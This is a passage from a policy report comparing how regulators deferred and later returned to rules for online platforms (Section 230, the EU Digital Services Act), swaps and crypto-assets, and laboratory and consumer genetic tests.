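Much of the change in American law has come through lawsuits over platforms' own conduct rather than users' posts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a driver's speed on a photograph, after a crash that killed their sons. Section 230 did not apply because the complaint was about the product's design. In 2024 another appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old who died attempting a dangerous "challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

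Thousands of suits now claim that social media platforms are defective because their features addict children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta has asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff's attention was held by other people's content, which Section 230 covers (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). It has asked the Supreme Court a similar question in a Nevada case (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

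On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued. Meta must therefore wait for a final judgment before it can appeal the trial judge's rejection of its Section 230 defence. The judge had rejected the defence only in part, ruling that Section 230 barred some of the claims about platform features.

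Critics regard this as a larger loss than it appears. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues that small services cannot afford years of litigation and will take down lawful posts to avoid it. Masnick adds that the judges misread the legislative history. Nguyen relied on a committee report that called the Senate's changes to the House text "minor modifications", but Jeff Kosseff, a historian of Section 230, says that negotiators added the disputed sentence specifically to stop lawsuits. The ruling does burden small services, but trial judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, so it matters only when they refuse.

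Sixteen days later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial in Oakland early. The company also accepted limits on children's daily use, an end to notifications during school hours, and age checks (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so this one does not count as a return, though it imposes on Instagram and Facebook many of the duties that Congress has debated for years.

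### The European directive and its reviews

The European Union started from a similar position. The E-Commerce Directive of 8 June 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation to run an online service and from making services monitor everything their users do. Companies that merely transmitted data received broad protection from liability. A company that hosted users' content was protected only if it did not know the content was illegal, or removed it promptly after finding out. Under this rule, Zeran's complaint to AOL would have put AOL's protection at risk.

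The directive did not specify what counted as a valid complaint, how fast "promptly" was, or what a user could do about a wrongful removal, and it did not cover search engines or links. Article 21 required the European Commission, which proposes EU law, to report on the directive before 17 July 2003 and every two years after that. Each report had to consider whether new proposals were needed on links, search tools and procedures for taking content down.

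The directive's review requirement comes close to planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to review a policy and running a programme to gather the evidence. Nine reports were due before the end of 2020, but the Commission published only the first, in November 2003, four months late. The Commission concluded then that it was too early to revise the directive. The closest thing to a second report was a staff paper of January 2012, which followed a public consultation and led to no legislation on hosting. The Commission faced no consequences for missing a deadline, because the directive stayed in force whether or not anyone reviewed it.

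Meanwhile, member states wrote their own rules. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines of up to €50 million. In November 2018 the EU itself gave video-sharing platforms duties to protect children and act against incitement. In 2019 it made large content-sharing services liable for their users' copyright infringement, and in 2021 it required platforms to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order.

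The Commission proposed a general replacement on 15 December 2020, citing, among other reasons, the growing differences between national laws. The Digital Services Act became law on 19 October 2022 and has applied to the whole industry since February 2024. It keeps the old protection for hosts almost word for word and adds the procedures that Article 21 had put off. Platforms must accept complaints, explain removals and hear appeals. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their services' risks each year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and the first, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. The Act leaves the courts to decide how far the hosts' protection covers search engines, which was one of the questions in Article 21.

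### Why one side amended and the other rebuilt

The United States and Europe both returned to the issue after about 22 years, so Europe's review clause had no visible effect on the timing. It was still useful, because it gave officials a standing mandate and a list of questions, most of which are answered in the Digital Services Act.

Federal pre-emption probably explains more. In the FCC's internet telephony case, diverging state rules helped push the regulator to act. The same happened in Europe, where platforms facing separate German and French rules had reason to prefer one European law. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so for two decades American states could not create that pressure. They had to find claims outside the section, such as consumer protection claims, which began to succeed only recently.

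Constitutional law also limited what Congress could do. The First Amendment protects much harmful speech from government action, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's rules on indecent material. Congress could act on sex trafficking and intimate images with little constitutional risk. The largest platforms are also American, so European legislators did not have to weigh the jobs and campaign money that those firms bring in the United States.

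### The credit and the blame

The early internet carries weight as a precedent in current debates, including in an expert report on frontier AI that California commissioned. Supporters of the early American approach credit it with the dominance of American internet companies. Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American law in the 1990s reduced the legal risks of handling other people's speech, files and data while Europe and Asia were stricter, and that the firms grew where the risk was lowest. The argument is most convincing for services that receive millions of posts a day, because they cannot check each one and could not survive if even a tiny share led to a trial.

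The evidence for the size of Section 230's effect is thin. Amazon and eBay started before the law existed, and Congress found in 1996 that online services were already flourishing. Section 230 never covered copyright. Since October 1998 a different American statute has protected hosts from copyright claims only if they remove infringing material on notice, much as the European directive did, and YouTube became the largest video site in the world under that rule. A 2011 study by Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, came closer to a measurement. It estimated that American cloud computing firms attracted $728 million to $1.3 billion in extra venture capital over two and a half years after a 2008 court ruling reduced the copyright risk of storing customers' recordings remotely. Legal risk does affect investment, but nobody has shown how much more of that risk an unconditional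 immunity removes than a conditional one.

The comparison with Europe also weakens some of the case against Section 230. European teenagers use the same Instagram as American ones, and Europe's hosting rules of 2000 didn't address addictive design either. Section 230 can fairly be blamed only for harms where a platform knew of a particular unlawful post or account and did nothing. Matthew Herrick, for example, sued the dating app Grindr because a former partner was using fake profiles to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace, more than a thousand of them by his account. Herrick had complained to Grindr repeatedly, but courts ruled against him under Section 230 in 2018 and 2019.

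On this evidence, Congress's decision to protect hosts in 1996 holds up better than its decision to do so without conditions or a review date. A duty to act on notice would have burdened platforms, and the court in *Zeran* was right that it invites false complaints. But platforms in Europe operated under that duty for two decades, and American platforms have operated under it for copyright.

| Entry | United States: Section 230 | European Union: E-Commerce Directive |
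|---|---|---|
| Deferral and stated reason | 8 February 1996; to keep a thriving market free of regulation (restated 1 July 1997: rules would soon be out of date) | 8 June 2000; takedown procedures and search tools left to regular review as the technology developed |
| Default while waiting | Allowed, with immunity from most civil and state-law claims | Allowed, with immunity for hosts until they know of illegal content |
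| Trigger | Trafficking advertisements on Backpage and the failed lawsuit over them | Diverging national laws; concern about illegal content and the power of large platforms |
| Years to reopening | 22.1 (20.7 from the 1997 Framework) | 20.5 (16.0 to the proposal on video platforms) |
| Years to return | 22.2 (20.8 from the 1997 Framework) | 22.4 (18.4 to the rules on video platforms) |
| Status in December 2026 | Returned narrowly, in 2018 and 2025; the general immunity remains and repeal bills are pending | Returned in full; the Digital Services Act is in force |

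## Financial instruments: swaps and crypto-assets

In the internet cases, legislators postponed rules for an industry that barely existed. Swaps were already a business worth trillions of dollars when Congress stopped the responsible agency from writing rules for them in 1998, and the agency had just begun to collect evidence. For crypto-assets, the main American regulator instead maintained that its old rules already covered them.

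### The swaps market before 1998

A swap is a contract in which two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on a variable such as an interest rate or the price of oil. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan can pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the floating rate in return. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to compensate the first if a borrower fails to repay a debt.

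Banks arrange swaps privately, but American law required futures, which are standard contracts, to trade on an exchange. A court that classed a swap as a future could therefore have made it unenforceable. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, removed most of this risk. In 1989 it announced that it would leave privately negotiated swaps alone, and in January 1993, using a new power from Congress, it formally exempted them. It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. The exemption covered only contracts between eligible parties, mostly institutions and large businesses, on terms that were not standardised and that took account of the other side's ability to pay.

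Five years later these conditions fitted the market less well. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) reported that some swaps had become standard products and that firms were proposing central systems to trade and settle them. The face value of outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Face value exaggerates the amount at risk, and the CFTC put the contracts' market value at about $860 billion. Federal auditors had counted 360 substantial losses among companies and other users of derivatives, the wider class of contracts that includes swaps.

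### Born's request for evidence

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, approved a request for public comment on whether its approach to swaps still made sense. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether swaps should go through a clearing house, a firm that stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. It also asked whether the industry could police itself. The CFTC said it had no result in mind and was open to loosening or tightening its conditions.

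Other officials had already tried to dissuade Born. Notes of a meeting that April record a worry that the market "could flee to London", according to *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO. Within hours of the CFTC's announcement, the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds, objected in public, according to *Lessons Learned?*. *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and warned of more legal uncertainty for swaps. The three officials were prepared to ask Congress for legislation.

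The worry about legal uncertainty had some basis. The 1993 exemption left in force a provision that restricts futures on securities, so a swap based on shares might still have been illegal if a court had classed it as a future. The worry had less basis for most other swaps, because the CFTC had promised to keep existing exemptions and apply any new restriction only to later contracts.

The Treasury then sent Congress a draft bill to limit the CFTC's powers over swaps. On 24 July Born told a House committee that a similar bill would prevent the agency from acting even in a market emergency (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). Six days later she gave a Senate committee the same warning about the Treasury's draft. In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion in derivatives at face value, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York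 organised a $3.6 billion rescue by fourteen banks and brokers.

On 21 October, Congress nonetheless used the spending package that contained the children's online privacy law to bar the CFTC from proposing or issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. The ban came eight days after the CFTC's extended deadline for comments, 13 October (CFTC, 1998). The derivatives committee of the Securities Industry Association (1998), a trade body for brokers, opened its comment letter by disagreeing with the agency.

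### What anyone learned during the wait

The delay was meant to give the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, time to study the question. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, had asked for the group's recommendations. In November 1999, after Born had left the CFTC, the group unanimously advised Congress to exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law.

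The study dealt mainly with the legal status of swaps. CFTC staff surveyed 16 jurisdictions between January 1998 and March 1999, but they asked how other countries regulated derivatives, not what risks American firms were taking. Official surveys measured the size of the whole market. The CFTC had asked about reporting in 1998, but no American regulator built a record of which firms owed what to whom, so waiting had little option value on the question that mattered most.

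President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000. It removed most swaps between large or professional parties from the CFTC's authority and barred the SEC from writing rules for swaps on securities, except to a limited extent against fraud. Like Section 230, it overrode state law, here gambling statutes that might have applied. The act had no expiry date and required no review. Congress had thus turned an earlier ban on CFTC rules, which lasted about five months, into a standing exclusion that the agencies could not lift themselves.

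### AIG and the argument over causes

According to the Bank for International Settlements, the face value of privately traded derivatives worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. American International Group (AIG), an insurer, was a large seller of credit default swaps. At the end of 2007 its swaps covered roughly $500 billion of debt, nearly $80 billion of it tied to securities built largely from mortgages. An insurance regulator would have required reserves against such contracts, but AIG set little money aside. Many of the contracts required it to hand over collateral if the debt lost value or if rating agencies downgraded the company, and both happened in 2008. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. Total federal commitments later reached $182 billion, which the government eventually recovered with a profit.

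The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Four of its ten members dissented. Three attributed the crisis mainly to a credit bubble, a housing bubble and financial firms that had borrowed too much. The fourth, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, blamed federal housing policy and argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps.

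The dissenters were right that swaps were not the main cause of the financial crisis. By face value, most swaps were on interest rates and caused little trouble, while the original losses came from mortgages. AIG also lost billions outside its swaps business, by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage debt. But credit default swaps made the damage worse. They let investors place further bets on the same mortgages and left AIG's customers relying on payments it could not make. Without records of who owed what, officials had to judge over a weekend how far AIG's failure would spread.

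It is less clear that Born could have prevented this. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in 1998, and the CFTC had asked questions but had not proposed a rule. Compulsory clearing would probably not have covered AIG's mortgage contracts, because clearing houses can handle only standard products. Capital and reporting requirements, which the CFTC had also asked about, could have limited AIG's position or at least revealed it.

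In May 2008, before the worst of the crisis, Congress gave the CFTC more power over energy swaps on electronic markets. Broader regulation came after the AIG rescue. The House passed its bill in December 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law on 21 July 2010. The act requires standard swaps to go through clearing houses and dealers to register, hold capital and report their trades. Most of these subjects had been in Born's 1998 request. The agencies then took years to write the detailed rules. Compulsory clearing began in March 2013, and the last phase of the collateral rules for uncleared swaps took effect in September 2022, twenty-four years after the request.

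### Crypto-assets under old law

A crypto-asset is a digital token whose ownership a network of computers records on a shared ledger, called a blockchain. The best known, bitcoin, dates from 2009. In March 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued guidance that companies exchanging such tokens were money transmitters under existing law, so they had to register and watch for money laundering. The guidance did not protect their customers' deposits.

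The SEC concluded in a report on 25 July 2017 that tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code, were securities and that their sellers should have registered the offering, but it brought no case. The DAO had sold about $150 million worth of tokens the year before and then lost roughly a third of the money to a hacker. The SEC relied on a 1946 Supreme Court ruling about orange groves, under which people hold a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work.

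The report left open which other tokens met that test. For nearly a decade the SEC regulated crypto mainly through informal guidance and enforcement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026). The SEC brought 46 crypto cases in 2023, by the consultancy Cornerstone Research's count. Courts did not settle the matter either. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had sold its token as a security to institutions, but not to members of the public who bought it on exchanges. Less than three weeks later another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

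Companies argued that having no dedicated rules was itself a burden. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quoted Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of the American exchange Coinbase, saying that even people who hate crypto "should want it regulated". According to the same article, the industry wanted a statute and not just a friendlier agency because a later president could reverse the SEC's approach again. The SEC had pursued crypto firms aggressively under President Biden, then changed course under President Trump.

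The complaint about uncertainty is fair, but the one about missing rules is weaker, because the SEC under chair Gary Gensler answered that the rules existed and that companies should register. Many firms did not want to register because crypto exchanges commonly combine trading, brokerage and custody of customers' assets, which securities law generally separates. Like the delivery robot companies, the crypto companies asking for a rule wanted a specific one.

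In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for crypto securities. The SEC refused on 15 December 2023, saying that existing law was workable, that it had other priorities, and that projects already under way might inform any later decision. The refusal is the clearest statement of deferral in this case study. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found the explanation inadequate and ordered the SEC to give a better one. As in the greenhouse gas case, the court did not order the agency to write a rule.

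### Japan after Mt. Gox

Japan regulated crypto exchanges sooner because a large one failed there early. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy on 28 February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth roughly $470 million. It later found 200,000 of them. That June a panel of the governing party still preferred to let the industry regulate itself. International standards against money laundering then added pressure for a law, and parliament passed one on 25 May 2016, 2.2 years after the bankruptcy. Since 1 April 2017 exchanges in Japan have had to register, keep customers' assets separate from their own and undergo outside audits.

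Japan's law requiring crypto exchanges to register did not stop theft. In January 2018 hackers took about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, which was operating while its application for registration was pending. Coincheck repaid its customers from its own funds. Parliament tightened the law in 2019, and exchanges must now keep at least 95 percent of customers' tokens offline or hold equivalent tokens of their own as cover.

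These rules were soon tested when FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let an affiliated trading firm use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. The day before the bankruptcy, Japan's regulator ordered the local subsidiary, FTX Japan, to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan had kept its customers' assets separate, and on 21 February 2023 it began letting them withdraw their money and tokens.

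Customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments. Most were due about 119 percent of the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy. When the payments began, the price of bitcoin had risen more than fivefold since that day, so a customer who had held bitcoin could buy back only about a fifth of it. Japanese customers got their actual bitcoin back after about three and a half months.

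In the United States, LedgerX, an FTX subsidiary that traded crypto derivatives under CFTC supervision, had also kept its customers' assets separate and stayed solvent. New York had required its own licence for crypto businesses since 2015, and FTX's American exchange, which did not have one, could not serve the state's residents. That protected New Yorkers from the collapse, though it also denied them services that other Americans could use.

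The comparison is imperfect because FTX had bought both subsidiaries only a year or so before it failed, so its managers had less time to get at their assets. Having a crypto law was not enough to protect customers. The Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, had passed one in 2020 and had registered FTX's local company under it. In Japan, the combination of a specific duty to separate customers' assets and a regulator that enforced it locally seems to have protected them.

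American rules might not have protected most of FTX's customers, because the main exchange operated offshore and did not accept US residents. But the rules could have protected customers of FTX's American exchange, who also had to wait for the bankruptcy court.

### Europe's general law

The European Union was slower than Japan. In July 2014 the European Banking Authority advised supervisors to discourage banks from holding virtual currencies until legislators had written a full set of rules. The European Commission proposed such rules in September 2020, after Facebook had announced plans for a global currency and several member states had begun writing their own laws. The EU adopted the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation on 31 May 2023, almost nine years after the Banking Authority's advice.

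The regulation requires exchanges and other service providers to protect customers' assets and obtain a licence, which is valid across the EU. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, must hold reserves and redeem the tokens on request. The main rules have applied since 30 December 2024, but member states could give existing firms until July 2026 to obtain a licence. The rules are too recent for good evidence on whether they reduce customers' losses. They also took effect after FTX's collapse, so they did not affect how its European customers fared.

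### Stablecoins and the stalled American bill

The United States did not quickly pass a general crypto law after FTX failed. The failure set back one bill that would have given the CFTC more authority over crypto trading, because Bankman-Fried had been the bill's most prominent supporter. The House first passed a broad crypto bill in May 2024, with strong backing from the industry, but the Senate never voted on it.

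Congress did act on stablecoins by passing the GENIUS Act, which the Senate approved by 68 votes to 30 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025) and President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. With some exceptions, only approved issuers may issue stablecoins for Americans to use in payments. These issuers must be subsidiaries of insured banks or companies that federal or state authorities have approved (Congress Docket, *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582*, 2025), and they must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins they issue. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

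In July 2025 the House passed a second bill, the CLARITY Act, to cover the rest of the market. It would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could move from the SEC's oversight to the CFTC's once its blockchain was certified as "mature", according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation-tracking site Amendment. The CFTC would get most of the authority, NPR reported, and critics objected that it is much smaller than the SEC.

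On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, which needed 60 votes. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Senators had not resolved whether companies may pay rewards to stablecoin holders, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). In December 2026 the bill is still stalled. Its text lapses if the Senate does not act by 3 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026). Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

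The vote helps test Callander's warning about crypto's campaign spending. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes an industry that spent at unparalleled levels in the 2026 midterm elections and still could not get its preferred law through the Senate. A bill there usually needs 60 votes to pass, so 41 senators can block it, and money is probably more effective at preventing rules than at obtaining them.

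### Is the SEC's wait over?

The SEC has started to write rules without waiting for Congress. On 18 August 2026 it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, its first formal attempt at a regime designed for crypto offerings, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes ‘Regulation Crypto Assets,’ Creating Tailored Crypto Offering Exemptions* (2026). The proposal would exempt some token sellers from ordinary securities registration but require them to make other disclosures. The SEC (2026) also proposed conditions under which a token would stop counting as part of a security, and took comments until 20 October. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has called the earlier approach "regulation by enforcement", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”* (2026).

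The opposition now comes from people who fear that new rules will protect investors less than the old law did. In late November the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they said could create loopholes (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). Regulators who return to a question they deferred can therefore loosen control as well as tighten it.

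This report treats the crypto-asset case as still open. A joint release from the SEC (2026) and the CFTC, in effect since 23 March 2026, is labelled a "final rule", but it does not count as a return because it interprets existing securities law and adds no new regime. The GENIUS Act is binding, but it covers stablecoins, not the general offering rules that Coinbase had asked for. The report counts the wait from the refusal of Coinbase's petition in 2023, because the 2017 DAO report claimed that existing law was sufficient and did not defer new rules. Counting from 2017 gives a better idea of how long companies and customers actually waited.

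For swaps, the waiting period starts with the 1998 ban on rulemaking. Counting from the 2000 act would leave out the time when Congress was supposed to be waiting for advice, and that act was closer to a decision never to regulate than to a postponement.

| Entry | Swaps, United States | Crypto-assets, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral and stated reason | 21 October 1998; to await a study by the main financial regulators | 15 December 2023; existing law was workable and other work might inform later rules (policy of relying on existing law since 25 July 2017) |
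| Default while waiting | Allowed, under exemptions and from 2000 by statute | Disputed; trading continued under threat of enforcement |
| Trigger | The 2008 financial crisis, above all the rescue of AIG | Industry demand |
| Years to reopening | 11.1 | 0.4, to the first House bill (6.8 from 2017) |
| Years to return | 11.7 (9.6 to the narrow law on energy swaps) | Open: at least 2.9 (at least 9.3 from 2017); stablecoins alone 1.6 (8.0 from 2017) |
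| Status in December 2026 | Returned; the Dodd-Frank rules are in force | Open; SEC rule proposed, CLARITY Act stalled in the Senate |

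## Health products: genetic tests, medical software and e-cigarettes

The SEC told crypto companies that existing law covered them, and it sued many that disagreed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines and medical devices, also claimed that existing law covered new health products, but for a long time it chose not to apply that law. It held back on regulating laboratory tests for nearly half a century and on setting a general policy for medical software for almost as long. It wrote a rule for e-cigarettes but then postponed the most important part.

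### Tests made and used in one laboratory

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Other tests come as kits that a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. Laboratory-developed tests include most newborn screening, genomic tests for cancer and some COVID-19 tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976 gave the FDA power to review medical devices, including test kits, before sale. The agency did not apply the law to tests that laboratories made for their own patients, most of which were then simple or meant for rare conditions. It first published its reasons in the 1990s. In a rule of 21 November 1997 on the ingredients that laboratories buy for their tests, it said that a laboratory developing a test was acting as a device manufacturer and came under its jurisdiction. It would hold back from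 enforcing the law because these tests had improved care and a large change in regulation could harm public health. The FDA dates its enforcement discretion to 1976, but 1997 is the safer starting date because the rule records both the decision and the reason.

Laboratories did face some control. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which Congress passed after reports of misread cervical smears, a different federal agency inspects their staff, equipment and accuracy. Its inspectors do not decide before a test goes on sale whether its result is useful for assessing a patient's health, and a test can measure a gene variant perfectly without predicting anything about the patient.

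Genetic testing made this gap more important. In September 1997 a task force convened by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy warned that laboratories could offer predictive genetic tests before anyone had shown that they predicted disease. It called for a standing advisory committee, which recommended in July 2000 that the FDA review all new genetic tests before use, whoever made them. The health secretary accepted the advice in January 2001, days before leaving office, but the next administration did not carry it out. A successor committee gave much the same advice in 2008.

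On 3 October 2014 the FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in oversight over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories argued that guidance is not binding, so the agency needed a formal rule to impose such duties. The FDA announced in November 2016, ten days after the presidential election, that it would not finish the guidance. In January 2017 it published a discussion paper and left the matter to Congress. A bill to create a new system for all diagnostic tests came close to passing in December 2022, but negotiators left it out of the year-end spending law.

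### What the FDA learned while it waited

The FDA had very little information about faulty laboratory tests because laboratories did not have to tell it what tests they sold or report errors to it. So in 2015 the agency relied on twenty case studies to argue for oversight, including one of an ovarian cancer test that its maker had withdrawn in 2008 after an FDA warning. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents laboratory professionals, published a case-by-case rebuttal. Neither side could say what share of tests was faulty.

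The pandemic produced better evidence both for and against requiring review before use. In an emergency the FDA did require laboratories to obtain authorisation for their COVID-19 tests. In February 2020, while the government's own test was failing, this requirement kept capable hospital laboratories from testing until the FDA relaxed it on the 29th. But FDA staff found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories for authorisation of their own molecular tests. The laboratories were working in a great hurry, so this probably overstates the usual failure rate. It still suggests that a laboratory's confidence in its own test is a weak substitute for outside review.

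### The rule of 2024 and the Texas ruling

The FDA proposed a rule in October 2023 and adopted it on 6 May 2024. The rule added the phrase "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products, according to the FDA's later notice withdrawing it. It covered almost 80,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories, though the FDA planned to phase in the requirements over four years and to spare most existing tests from review.

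Two groups of laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first deadline, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule. The court held that a device is a physical article, whereas a laboratory that runs its own test performs a professional service. It found that Congress had put laboratories under the 1988 law and that the FDA had no authority over their services. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, writes that the FDA's authority over these tests has been among the most contested questions in food and drug law for decades.

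The long wait weakened the FDA's legal position. Congress wrote the 1988 law while the FDA was leaving laboratories alone, so a judge could read that law as the complete system for regulating them. Bills to give the FDA explicit authority then failed repeatedly, which suggested that it lacked that authority. Laboratories meanwhile built a large industry on the understanding that they did not need approval. If the FDA's reading was right, ordinary hospital laboratories had been breaking federal law for almost fifty years. The Supreme Court had also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that ruling, the readings that deserve most respect are those an agency adopted soon after a law passed and has not changed since.

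The FDA had lost this way before, in 2000, when the Supreme Court struck down its rule on cigarettes. This was partly because the agency had denied for decades that it had power over tobacco, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws on that assumption. The FDA's history with laboratory tests was less damaging, since it had claimed power over them from the 1990s, but it still lost. In American law a power can weaken if a regulator doesn't use it, a risk the models of waiting leave out.

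The FDA did not appeal. *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from AABB, a blood and transfusion association that had opposed the rule, reports that the agency removed the added words from its regulations on 19 September 2025. The trade magazine Clinical Lab Products described the outcome as a return to enforcement discretion, which fits poorly with a ruling that the agency has no power to enforce. The law firm Haynes Boone warns that the exemption covers only tests that one laboratory designs, makes and uses, and that every other diagnostic test still needs FDA clearance or approval. New York State reviews many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may offer them to its residents. New federal review of these tests would probably need an act of Congress.

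### Genetic tests sold to consumers

The narrow definition mattered for companies that sold genetic tests directly to the public. In November 2007 the Californian company 23andMe began selling a $999 saliva kit that estimated customers' risk of various diseases without their seeing a doctor. The FDA took no public action until May 2010, when Pathway Genomics announced that it would sell kits in Walgreens drugstores. In June the FDA told 23andMe and four other firms by letter that their products were medical devices. It rejected the defence that these were laboratory-developed tests, because no single laboratory both developed and used them.

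The following month, federal auditors reported that they had sent DNA from the same five people to four companies, and that the companies' results often disagreed. One donor was told that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. Evidence of a problem with the tests was therefore public less than three years after sales began.

23andMe applied for clearance in 2012 but, according to the FDA, stopped communicating with the agency in May 2013 while expanding its advertising. On 22 November 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the health service. The warning letter said a wrong result could, for example, lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery after a false positive for a breast cancer mutation, or lead a patient to change the dose of a blood thinner without advice. The company stopped giving health reports to new customers within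 two weeks but kept selling ancestry reports.

The FDA and 23andMe then settled on a workable system fairly quickly. In February 2015 the FDA authorised the company's test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, after 23andMe had shown that the test was accurate and that ordinary people understood the result. In April 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's disease. It also arranged for companies to add similar risk reports after passing a single review. The FDA required proof of what the results meant, which most laboratory-developed tests still do not have to provide.

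The agency succeeded here and failed with laboratories because it was dealing with a handful of young companies whose products hospitals did not depend on. Customers also had no doctor to question the result, and the agency sent its first letters only three years after the first sales. However, there is little evidence that the 2013 order prevented injuries. Surveys of early customers found that few had made drastic medical decisions because of their results, so the warning was based mainly on potential harm.

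### The 2008 law on genetic discrimination

Congress took the opposite approach to people's fear that insurers and employers would use genetic test results against them, acting before many such cases were known. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a first bill at the end of 1995, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law more than twelve years later, on 21 May 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, and employers from using it to hire, dismiss or promote.

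The few incidents on record included a government laboratory in California that had tested employees for sickle-cell trait and other conditions without their knowledge, and a railway that had secretly tested workers who claimed compensation for wrist injuries. The stronger argument was that patients were refusing useful tests and staying out of research because they feared what an insurer might do later.

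The bill had few opponents, but they included House leaders. The Senate passed versions without a dissenting vote in 2003 and 2005, and House leaders did not bring them to the floor. Business groups argued that the problem the bill addressed hardly existed. The final votes were 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. A law proposed early can therefore take as long to pass as one proposed late, partly because little harm is visible yet.

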